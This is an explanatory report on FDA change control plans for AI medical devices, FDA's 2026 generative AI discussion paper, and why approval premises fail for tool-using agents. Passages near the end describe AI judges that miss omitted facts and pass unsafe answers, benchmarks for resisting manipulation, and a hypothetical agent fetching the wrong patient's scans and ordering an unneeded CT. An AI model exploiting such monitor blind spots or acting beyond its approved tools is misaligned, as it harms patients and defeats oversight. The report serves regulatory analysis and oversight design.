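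A companion guidance for all devices, with or without AI, was apparently still a draft in August 2026. FDA published the draft on August 22, 2024, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version as a priority for the year that ended on September 30, 2026. The guidance does not appear in FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*, but the newest entry on that list dates from December 3, 2025. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's copy, was still labeled "draft" in August 2026. The maker of an insulin pump without AI can already use section 515C, but it should treat the detailed recommendations for such devices as provisional.

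FDA is still working on related guidance. It published a draft on the whole life cycle of AI devices in January 2025 and made finalizing it a priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

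### What FDA approves in advance

When FDA authorizes a plan, it approves specific changes and the tests they must pass. A later change is consistent with the plan only if the plan lists it and the maker carries it out using the plan's methods and meets its performance standards. The X-ray company's plan therefore doesn't cover a model that was retrained as planned but failed the test, or an unlisted function, even one that works perfectly.

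FDA has to be satisfied with every listed change before it authorizes the plan. For a 510(k) device, FDA must find that the device, including each planned change, is substantially equivalent to the older device. For the other routes, it must find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

The maker still has to produce the evidence it would have sent to FDA in a new submission, but it keeps that evidence in its own records. The plan therefore mainly removes outside review of the results before release. FDA reviews how the maker will test the retrained model, and the maker alone then determines whether the model has passed.

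This makes the company's quality system important, and FDA can sometimes refuse a plan if the system is poor. On the premarket approval route, FDA must refuse if the company's manufacturing methods, facilities or controls don't meet the quality requirements. On the 510(k) route, it can withhold clearance over such a failure only if the failure is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. A company with a mediocre quality system could therefore get a plan for a 510(k) device, even though the plan relies on that system to catch a bad update.

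If a plan is weak, FDA may ask the maker to revise it during the review. If problems remain, FDA can still authorize an otherwise acceptable device once the maker withdraws the plan. The maker then follows the ordinary rule for changes.

### The description of modifications

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Improve the model with new data" would be too vague. An entry for the X-ray software might state that the company will retrain the model to detect more collapsed lungs, using the same kind of image from the same patient population.

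The description should also state how often the maker expects to update the device, and whether people or software will make the changes. With most software, someone at the company decides to release each new version. A device can also learn continuously, adjusting itself as new data arrive. FDA is willing to consider plans for such devices, although it acknowledges that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set boundaries on the automatic changes. For instance, the X-ray software might adjust how suspicious an image has to look before the software moves it up the queue, but only between two limits that FDA has seen.

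Finally, the maker has to state whether every copy of the device will change the same way. One hospital's scanner may produce darker images than another's, so the best settings may differ between them. FDA allows such local changes if the plan explains which conditions justify them. Each hospital could eventually have its own version of the device, and the information available to users there should match that version.

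### The modification protocol

The modification protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and release each listed change. FDA expects it to cover data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. It also recommends a table that links every change to the methods that apply to it. For the X-ray software, an abridged version of such a table might look like this:

| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update |
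|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to detect more collapsed lungs | New X-rays from five hospitals for training, and 300 positive and 700 negative X-rays from three other hospitals for testing | Adjust the model's numerical weights after every 20,000 new images, and leave its structure alone | Meet preset limits for missed cases and false alarms | Send all hospitals the same version, with notice |
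| Accept images from two more models of scanner | X-rays from both scanners, with a separate test set for each | Adjust only the step that standardizes brightness | Meet the same limits on each scanner | Send all hospitals the same version, with a new list of scanners |

Developers of AI models use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and test data to measure the chosen version. The test data must stay hidden from the developers. Otherwise they may fit the model to the test data, even unintentionally, and the score will overstate how well the model works on new patients. FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training or tuning data.

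The protocol also has to explain how the company will establish the correct answer for each image, which FDA calls the reference standard. For example, two radiologists might read each X-ray independently, with a third settling disagreements. FDA asks how many clinicians will take part, their qualifications, and what the company will do with ambiguous or missing results. These details can determine whether a model passes, because a company free to drop every X-ray on which its radiologists disagreed would be testing the model mainly on easy cases.

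The data should represent the patients the device is meant for, including their age, sex, race and disease severity. The data should also stay current. A company that keeps adding images to an old collection may end up testing mostly on images from scanners that hospitals no longer use, so FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a certain quantity of new data, a fixed date, or drift, meaning that the images or patients have gradually come to differ from those in the training data. If the maker also wants to change the model's structure, such as by adding layers to a neural network, it has to justify that separately.

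For performance evaluation, the protocol specifies the test design, measurements, statistical methods and passing results. The manufacturer should test the whole device, including any hardware the software controls, after each change and for the planned changes together.

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Like the Common Criteria rules on successive minor changes, this guards against small changes adding up. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, and allowed the detection rate to drop by two percentage points each time, five updates could lower it by ten points without any of them failing a test.

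**Updates.** The maker explains how it will install the change, what it will tell users, whether they need new training, and what happens to those still on an old version. It should also describe how it will monitor the device in use. FDA asks makers, for example, whether users can decline an update, whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version, and how it will respond if harmful incidents become more frequent. It also asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell them about any clinically important difference.

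### When does a retrained model pass?

Suppose the X-ray company retrains its model, and the new version detects a collapsed lung in 276 of the 300 test images that show one, or 92%. The true detection rate could be lower, since these images might by chance be easier than usual. Under its plan, the company therefore compares the pass mark with a lower confidence bound, which allows for that chance, instead of with the 92%.

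The Wilson score interval is a standard way to calculate such a bound. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the lower bound is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 300, the top of the fraction is about 0.9264 − 0.0314 = 0.8950, and the bottom is about 1.0128. Dividing gives 88.4%. If the true rate were below 88.4%, the probability of getting at least 276 out of 300 would be roughly 2.5% at most.

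If the plan requires a lower bound of at least 88%, the model narrowly passes, since 275 detections would have given a bound of 87.99%. If the plan requires 90%, the model fails, because that would have taken 281 detections.

Whether a model passes depends on the number of test cases as well as the floor. If the model had detected 920 out of 1,000 cases, also 92%, the lower bound would have been about 90.2%, enough to pass the stricter requirement. A company that could set the sample size after seeing the first results might keep adding cases until the model passed. FDA therefore asks makers to explain in the plan how they will determine the sample size and carry out the rest of the statistical analysis.

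A high detection rate alone proves little, because software that marked every X-ray as urgent would detect all 300 cases and be useless. FDA asks how the maker will ensure that improving one measure doesn't unacceptably worsen another. The X-ray plan might require the upper bound for the false alarm rate to stay below 15%. If the retrained model wrongly marks 77 of the 700 negative X-rays, the observed rate is 11% and the Wilson upper bound is about 13.5%, so the model meets this requirement too.

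A model can also pass the overall test while performing poorly in one group. Suppose that 60 of the 300 positive X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The model detects 48 of these (80%) and 228 of the other 240 (95%). It detects 276 in total and passes the 88% floor, although it misses one in five cases among some of the sickest patients. FDA asks makers to identify high-risk subgroups that need their own evaluation. If the company left portable machines out of its plan and FDA didn't notice, the company could release this model.

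A weak model can also pass through repeated attempts. If a model's true detection rate is exactly 88%, it has about a 1.7% chance of scoring 276 or more out of 300. If the company tests ten such models, each on a fresh set of 300 cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 15%. Reusing the same test set creates a different problem, because the developers gradually learn what is in it. FDA asks how the maker will guard against this.

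The plan should also commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change if an evaluation fails. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. This would presumably allow a retest after a corrupted image file but not after a poor score.

### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes before making any of them. FDA recommends that it:

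1. compare the device with each change made individually to the device with none of them
2. discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including harm to patients and unintended bias
3. explain how the tests in the protocol keep the device reasonably safe and effective
4. discuss how making one change affects another
5. describe the cumulative effect of making all the changes

The fourth point matters for the X-ray software. If the company starts accepting images from two new scanners and later retrains the model mostly on those images, the model may get worse at reading images from the old scanners. Each change might look harmless by itself. To guard against this, the company could require every retrained model to meet the limits on each supported scanner.

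The assessment also has to cover the rest of the device. If a hospital's alarm system receives the software's output, for example, a higher rate of false alarms could lead staff to ignore the alarms.

Common Criteria developers also have to judge the combined effect of their changes, but they do so after making them. In a PCCP, the maker has to predict how changes will interact, and can overlook an interaction that would have been obvious in the finished product. This is a good reason to keep the list of planned changes short and to test the whole device after each change.

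### Which changes suit a plan

FDA considers three types of change potentially suitable:

- Better measured performance, from retraining on new data of the same kind from the same population.
- New inputs or compatible equipment, such as another model of scanner, an updated operating system, or in limited cases an extra piece of data such as the patient's age.
- Some changes in use, such as specifically authorizing the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once enough data about them are available.

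The changes in a plan should be meant to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. A change that is suitable for one device may be too risky for another, and some changes may not belong in a plan for any device. FDA therefore encourages manufacturers to discuss a proposed plan with its reviewers before filing, especially for high-risk, life-sustaining or implanted devices.

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. Suppose the X-ray company finds that its model could also learn to recognize pneumonia. The 300 positive test images show collapsed lungs, the radiologists labeled them for that condition, and the 88% floor reflects the consequences of missing it. This evidence doesn't show how well the software finds pneumonia or how many missed cases would be acceptable. The company would need a new marketing submission, even if it retrained the model in the same way as before.

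The restriction on intended use comes from section 515C, but it also makes practical sense because FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for a particular purpose, and the same performance can be adequate for one purpose and dangerous for another. If the software misses 8% of collapsed lungs when it sorts the queue, a radiologist still reads those images, but later. If hospitals used the software to decide which X-rays no radiologist needed to read, the missed patients might go untreated. The model and its test results would be the same, but FDA reviewed them only for sorting the queue.

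FDA is nearly as strict about the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. It expects that most changes to them are too difficult to assess in advance, but it may allow some, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional device.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples shows that a clear improvement can still fall outside a plan. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and other measurements indicate that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, retraining significantly reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin, so the maker updates the labeling and releases the new version under the plan.

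In another scenario, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. Doctors might value this more than fewer false alarms. But the plan contained no methods for testing such predictions, so the maker must file a new submission before adding prediction to the device's indications.

### What users learn about the changes

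The law requires a device's labeling, meaning the instructions and other information supplied with it, to include adequate directions for use. FDA can also require labeling needed for safe use as the device changes under a plan. It recommends telling users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use.

After the maker changes the device, the labeling should describe the change, summarize the data behind it and the device's current performance, and explain how users will hear about updates. For the X-ray software, a hospital should be able to find out that the new version detected 276 of 300 cases and which scanners the test covered.

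The labeling should not describe planned changes that the maker has not yet made, because users might think the device already includes them. If the labeling presents a planned change as already made, the device may be illegally labeled. Planned changes belong in the public summary of FDA's decision instead. FDA recommends that this summary also include the testing methods and the performance requirements, but makers may leave out trade secrets. How much an outsider can check therefore depends partly on what the maker treats as confidential.

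### Departing from the plan or changing it

Suppose one of the three test hospitals withdraws, and the X-ray company replaces it with a hospital that also supplied training data. Retraining is a planned change, but the company hasn't followed the protocol. FDA calls this a deviation, whether the company couldn't follow the plan or chose not to. Deciding not to make a planned change, or filing a new submission for it instead, is not a deviation.

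If a maker notices the problem before release, the ordinary rule applies. A listed change that didn't follow the protocol will probably need a new submission, since a plan contains only changes that would generally have needed one anyway. The maker assesses an unlisted change like any other. A maker that considers a deviation insignificant should discuss it with FDA.

According to FDA, a deviation from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell across state lines. If the manufacturer releases the device anyway, FDA can respond with measures such as seizing the devices or seeking a court injunction. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, the certificate just doesn't cover a version changed without maintenance or re-evaluation, and the vendor can usually go on selling that version to customers who don't require a certificate.

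The company generally can't change the plan on its own either. Suppose the floor for the X-ray software is 90%, and the company decides after the failed test that 88% would have been reasonable. It may be right, but lowering the floor changes the protocol, and FDA expects most changes to a plan to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company therefore has to submit the revised plan and get authorization before using it. A shorter application, the special 510(k), may be enough if the company is changing only its own device and plan and well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. FDA also asks for a summary of the changes and focuses its review on them.

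A plan applies only to the version of the device that FDA authorized it with. If the company later applies to add pneumonia and wants to keep making changes this way, it has to include a plan for the modified device. In the application, the company also summarizes the updates it has already released, so that FDA knows what the software can currently do. FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate if the company followed the plan.

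## How change plans have been used, and what generative AI does to them

FDA first proposed change plans for AI devices, but by the end of 2024 few AI devices had one. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 53 devices with an authorized plan, only 15 of which used AI. FDA had authorized 1,016 AI-enabled devices by then, so about 1.5% of them had a plan.

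This percentage understates how popular plans were among makers who could have asked for one. FDA's list of AI-enabled devices goes back to 1995 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*), while the first plans appeared as early as 2020 (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 law firm alert). Section 515C dates only from the end of 2022, and FDA's final guidance came in the last month of the count. The share among recent devices was therefore higher, though the totals don't show by how much. The Congressional Research Service gives a more recent figure of about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but this doesn't show how many of the additional ones have plans.

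Device makers have reason to want change plans, which can spare them repeated applications. Carvalho and colleagues report that the makers of 1,678 devices with premarket approval had filed 53,315 supplements, or about 32 per device. (The article prints the average as 3,177, apparently because of a lost decimal point.) But most AI-enabled devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, so these figures are weak evidence of how often AI-enabled devices change.

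Carvalho and colleagues expect plans to shorten waits and reduce work for regulators. This is plausible, but the number of plans doesn't show how many makers have used them or how the changed devices performed, and the makers keep the test results. To find out whether plans work, researchers would have to identify the devices that makers changed under a plan, then compare the old and new versions on patients the makers didn't select.

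### Plans outside the United States

In 2023 the FDA, its British counterpart and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change plans in devices that use machine learning. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the principles are meant to keep a device safe and effective throughout its life. One is transparency, which means users should know what the device is for and how it performs before and after a change. The principles give the three agencies a common idea of a good plan. Unlike section 515C in the United States, they don't by themselves exempt a maker from filing a new application.

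The EU has put a similar idea into law. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices, to have a system reassessed after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment. The provider has to describe those changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant with the Act.

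Carvalho and colleagues complain that the EU AI Act doesn't say clearly what counts as substantial or which changes a provider can plan. The EU's Common Criteria scheme has the same gap in its rule on minor changes "determined in advance". Section 515C is also short, but FDA has added detailed guidance on how to describe and test a planned change. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, but these had not been published when Carvalho and colleagues wrote in 2025. AI devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, so a change that needs no new assessment under one law may still need one under the other.

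### The discussion paper of August 2026

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, in response to a request. Suppose the company that makes the X-ray software adds a function that drafts the radiologist's report, using a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that can be adapted to many tasks) rented from another company. The function can word the same finding in many ways, and the other company can change the model.

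FDA discusses such products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on August 18, 2026. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in how FDA regulates these devices, and doesn't communicate what evidence FDA expects in a submission. The paper also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it. FDA asked for comments by October 19.

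Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Change plans took more than five years to get from a discussion paper to final guidance. During those years FDA made policy by authorizing individual devices, and it could do the same for generative AI.

Few if any FDA-authorized devices use generative AI, so there is almost no experience to draw on. The Congressional Research Service writes that FDA does not appear to have authorized any, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for device makers, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that contains a language model, in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a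 fixed protocol.

### Risk and testing before sale

FDA is considering a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the device does, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reports some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department is high risk. When the device acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

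The same product can fall in different parts of the grid, because a chat may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. FDA would therefore judge realistic conversations as a whole. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive.

FDA is considering a way of testing the device that is modeled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases scored by rules fixed in advance. Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks could cover, including whether the device recognizes an emergency, stays within its intended role when a user tries to manipulate it, calculates doses correctly, and works equally well for speakers of different dialects. The maker would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. It might run the device on past patients' records, let it work alongside doctors without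 showing them its output, or carry out a prospective study, though FDA doesn't expect every device to need one.

The maker would test the finished device as users will receive it, not just the foundation model. For the X-ray company, this means testing the model together with its standing instructions, the medical sources it uses, and the filters on its output. After a change, the company could rerun the same tests and compare the new results with the original ones.

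*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device with open-ended outputs. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from those requirements. A company can require its detector to find 88% of collapsed lungs, but it's harder to specify what a good report must contain for every X-ray a hospital might take. Without that specification, the company can't tell whether a new version is worse.

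### Updates by the model's developer

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA notes three ways in which these devices may change: the maker updates or retrains the software, the model itself evolves, or an outside developer updates the foundation model. Performance can also drift with no edit at all. Applied to the drafting function, FDA's existing guidance on plans would probably give these results:

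| Change | Who starts it | Can the X-ray company put it in a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the model's standing instructions | The X-ray company | Yes, if the purpose of the new wording is specific enough to test |
| A newer edition of the clinical guidelines the model consults | The X-ray company | Yes, with test cases for the advice that has changed |
| A new version of the foundation model | The model's developer | Only in general terms, because the company doesn't know what will change or when |
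| Different patients or scanners, with no edit to the software | Neither company | As a trigger for new tests or retraining, but not as a change to authorize |

The third row shows the main difficulty. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a tension in using plans, which cover changes defined in advance, for systems whose changes are hard to define beforehand. FDA still mentions plans as one way to handle some of these changes. It is also considering other rules, from having the maker record a change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorization before the change.

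The X-ray company could ask the developer for a fixed version of the model and notice before any update. Innolitics recommends that makers negotiate both. These terms would give the company time to test a new version, but the developer may eventually stop offering the old one. If the new version then fails the tests, the company has to repair the drafting function, switch to another model or withdraw the function.

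Without a fixed version, the company first has to notice that the model has changed. In October 2024, Innolitics published questions for FDA that included one possible method, running the same performance test every night and looking for unexpected differences. A generative model can give different answers to the same request even when nobody has changed it, so the company would have to know how much variation is normal. FDA has now asked the public how makers should detect and evaluate such updates.

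A plan could also authorize any new version of the model that passes a fixed set of tests. In public comments at a 2024 FDA meeting, Innolitics' representative described a change plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This approach works for the collapsed-lung detector, which has one narrow task. A new foundation model could pass every test of report drafting but also begin to recommend treatments, which no test covered. The plan would need to test both how well the function does its job and whether it does things it must not do. Even then, FDA would be approving a change without knowing what it was, whereas the existing guidance asks for a description of each modification.

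### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

Because tests before sale can't cover everything such a device may produce, FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks at that stage and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible components of a monitoring program:

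- running the benchmarks again at intervals, against thresholds set in advance
- having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs
- watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a pre-sale study examines one version on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Makers would also save money before they have any revenue. Innolitics' clients would benefit, but the argument about unpredicted failures is sound, particularly if the model changes soon after the study.

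The drawback is that monitoring finds a failure only after the device is in use, and rare failures can take a long time to find. Suppose an update causes the drafting function to leave out one collapsed lung in 20, and 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung. One report in 1,000 is then wrong in this way. If clinicians review 100 random reports a month, the chance that their sample includes at least one such report is

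$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

On average, the clinicians would take more than ten months to find the first one. At 20,000 reports a month, the device would have produced about 200 of them by then. To have a 95% chance of finding one within a month, the clinicians would have to review about 3,000 reports.

Running the benchmarks again would work much better in this case. A test set with 300 collapsed lungs would contain about 15 of the new omissions. But benchmarks only catch failures that someone thought to include in the test set, so the company would need both methods. It would also need a quick way to return to the old version.

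FDA also asks whether AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and notes that someone would have to evaluate those systems too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI judges, models that grade the output of other models. In a comparison of eight designs, the judges detected added or altered content well, but were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Failing to mention a collapsed lung would be an error of this kind. In another study, of software that advises doctors who treat children, judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

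A judge can also change. In an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, changing the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the X-ray company's monitoring scores suddenly fell, the cause might be a change in the drafting function, the judge or the patients. To check the judge, the company could have it grade a fixed set of reports that clinicians had already graded.

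Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing a changed system directly with the version it would replace, on cases not used in its development. Independent assessors should judge the results without knowing which version produced which output. The team should set the pass marks and the conditions for going back to the old version beforehand. Most of this would fit easily into the modification protocol of a change plan. But the comparison requires access to the old version, which a company that rents its model may no longer have.

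Lenz doubts that FDA will make the exchange in practice. FDA has said in guidance on other devices that later data can sometimes make up for open questions about effectiveness at the time of authorization, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She adds that FDA's quality system rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device may drift without a design change. FDA might therefore have to amend the rules, and she thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority.

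### Master files for foundation models

A device maker often knows little about how an outside company trained its model or where the model fails. FDA suggests a voluntary file that the model's developer would submit to it in confidence, under an existing program for device master files. According to Hall Render, the file could describe:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
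- its known limitations and failures, with results on health care benchmarks and for different groups of patients
- its safety guardrails
- the developer's commitments about updates, and whether logs are available for audits

With the developer's permission, a maker could refer to the file in its own submission. FDA's reviewers could then consult the file, and the developer would not have to disclose its contents to the maker or the public. The developer would have to submit the information only once, even if 20 makers used the same model.

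A master file contains what the developer says about its model, which FDA would consider when reviewing a particular device. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. This is a major difference from composite evaluation under Common Criteria, where the lower layer already has its own certificate.

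The arrangement also helps FDA more than it helps the maker. The X-ray company has to decide which tests would reveal a bad update, but the list of known failures may be in a file it can't read. A commitment from the developer to announce updates would help the company more, if it covered makers as well as FDA.

FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks developers could use openness to compete for makers' business. That may persuade a developer that wants medical customers, but one with few of them could reasonably decide the file isn't worth the effort.

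### Agents that use external tools

FDA asks separately about agents. Many of their uses in hospitals, such as paperwork and coordinating appointments, may fall outside FDA's authority. Hall Render says an agent could count as a device if it controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action.

One of the ten benchmark elements is for agents. According to Innolitics, it covers whether the agent plans within safe limits, detects tool errors, and stops for a person's approval before doing something it can't undo. FDA also asks whether agents need further evaluation or oversight because they act over several steps, use outside tools, and leave people fewer chances to review their work. It doesn't propose separate rules for agents.

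Suppose the drafting function becomes an agent that can fetch a patient's earlier scans and order a new one. It could fetch the wrong patient's scans, compare them with today's X-ray and order an unnecessary CT scan. The report might still describe today's X-ray correctly, so a reviewer who reads only the report would see nothing wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues note more generally that a correct answer can follow an unsafe series of steps, and that evaluators may need a record of the agent's actions and tool calls.

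The tests would apply to the agent as configured for use, with the tools it has at that time. If a hospital later connects it to a pharmacy system, the benchmark results no longer describe the whole device. This change comes from the user, which isn't one of the three sources of change Arnold & Porter describes.

### Disagreements in the comments

FDA received more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

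Provider groups want the companies that make generative AI devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A doctor who reads an AI-drafted report can't tell that someone replaced the model overnight. A maker that rents the model may not know either, and only the hospital sees how the device performs on its own patients. The maker could therefore be legally responsible and still need the hospital's data to monitor the device. FDA has asked how to divide this work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

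Business groups are more concerned about new regulatory burdens. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid as a guide to managing risk and choosing evidence, but opposes using it as an unofficial system of device classes. The Chamber argues that if a small difference in position on the grid brought much heavier requirements, companies would design their products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It asks FDA for objective criteria and worked examples, and doesn't want FDA to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it.

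The Chamber also rejects the term "competency" because it suggests that a device has general abilities like a doctor's. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device is supposed to perform. Such tests would give makers a clearer baseline for judging later changes. However, they would also have to include attempts to make the device do other tasks, or an update that expanded what it does could go unnoticed.

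Comments on an earlier FDA request, about monitoring AI devices in use, were similarly divided. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device companies, also argued that FDA's powers were sufficient for generative AI, but the American College of Radiology said FDA needed to update its routes to market.

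To solve part of the problem, AdvaMed (2024) suggested adapting change plans so that FDA sets guardrails when it authorizes a generative device, and the maker can then modify the device within them. The X-ray company, for example, might be free to adopt any new model as long as the drafting function never recommended treatment and continued to pass its tests. FDA would then be approving limits more than a list of changes. It is uncertain how far current law permits this. AdvaMed has already called FDA's existing guidance on plans "inconsistent with the statutory authority", according to BioWorld's *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*, and FDA's discussion paper doesn't address the legal question.

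## Where the assumptions behind both systems fail for agents

AdvaMed's suggestion of free modification within guardrails would drop the requirement that a maker describe its changes in advance. That requirement is one of six premises that Common Criteria and FDA's change plans rely on between them:

1. Someone can list exactly what was approved.
2. A party answerable for the product learns of each change before anyone uses the changed version, and can stop it.
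3. A competent person can judge the effect of a change from the change itself and the earlier evidence.
4. The maker can describe future changes, and write tests for them, in advance.
5. The product's purpose stays the same.
6. Changes come slowly enough for someone to review them.

Not every procedure needs all six. Ordinary Common Criteria maintenance, for example, does not need the fourth, because the developer makes the change before anyone judges it.

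Suppose a company has an office agent that answers mail, arranges meetings and prepares expense claims. A certifier examined the agent with 20 tools and approved it, but the agent may install more from a public registry when it needs them for a task. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools made by others. Programs called MCP servers each provide one or more tools. Some servers run on the company's computers. Others run on the publisher's, and the company has only an address to send requests to.

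### Listing what was approved

The certifier can list the names and version numbers of 20 tools on the day of approval, but the list is out of date as soon as the agent installs something. A single installation can add several tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers drawn at random. The median server offered eight tools, and one offered 300.

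The original 20 names may not stay accurate either. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry in August 2026. None of the records defined the servers' tools, because the registry's format has no place for definitions. A publisher can therefore change what a tool does without leaving a trace in the registry. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most were probably routine migrations, but the registry had no way to distinguish a migration from a takeover, and neither did an agent already using the server.

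Skills have a similar problem. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) matched skills in a public registry with copies in developers' projects, and found that developers adapt the copies to the project, and the copies tend to grow. So two companies that list the same skill by its registry name may be giving their agents different instructions.

The obvious remedy is pinning versions, which means recording the exact version of each tool and refusing any other. This works fairly well for tools on the company's own computers. But *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pinned the versions of 16 published MCP servers and sent them the same requests repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools stopped giving the responses first recorded, three of them after a reinstall of the same version. Pinning a server's version doesn't necessarily prevent changes in the other software it loads or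 the outside data it uses. The sample was small, and some of the differences may have been harmless, such as a search that returned a newer page. Still, a pinned version number is weaker evidence of unchanged behavior than it appears to be.

The company can't pin any part of a remote tool without the publisher's help. Placing the tool outside the certificate's boundary would make the list exact again, but the certificate would cover less.

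A company that pins its skills also goes without improvements and any security fixes until someone reviews the new version. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that called for a rule added to a skill after its first version. Judges who didn't know which version an agent had used found its final result correct about 10 percentage points more often with the latest version than with the first.

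### Learning of a change in time

The developer of a firewall knows about a patch because it wrote the patch. With agents, the party that knows about a change is often not the one responsible for the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user, the operator that configures the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they use. If a publisher changes a remote tool that sorts mail, it isn't answerable for the office agent that uses the tool. The company operating the agent is answerable but may not know about the change, and the employee who asked for sorted mail is even less likely to know.

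*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats published that March, states that the software connecting agents to servers did not at the time alert users when a tool's definition changed. A device maker that rents a foundation model can try to negotiate notice of changes from its one supplier, but a company that uses tools from a dozen small publishers probably has no contract with most of them.

The company could require a person to approve each installation. Its computers can hold an installation until that person agrees, which restores the premise for new tools and for updates to local ones. Approval doesn't restore the premise for remote tools, because a publisher can change them between requests without sending anything to the company's computers. The company can disconnect a changed tool only after noticing the change.

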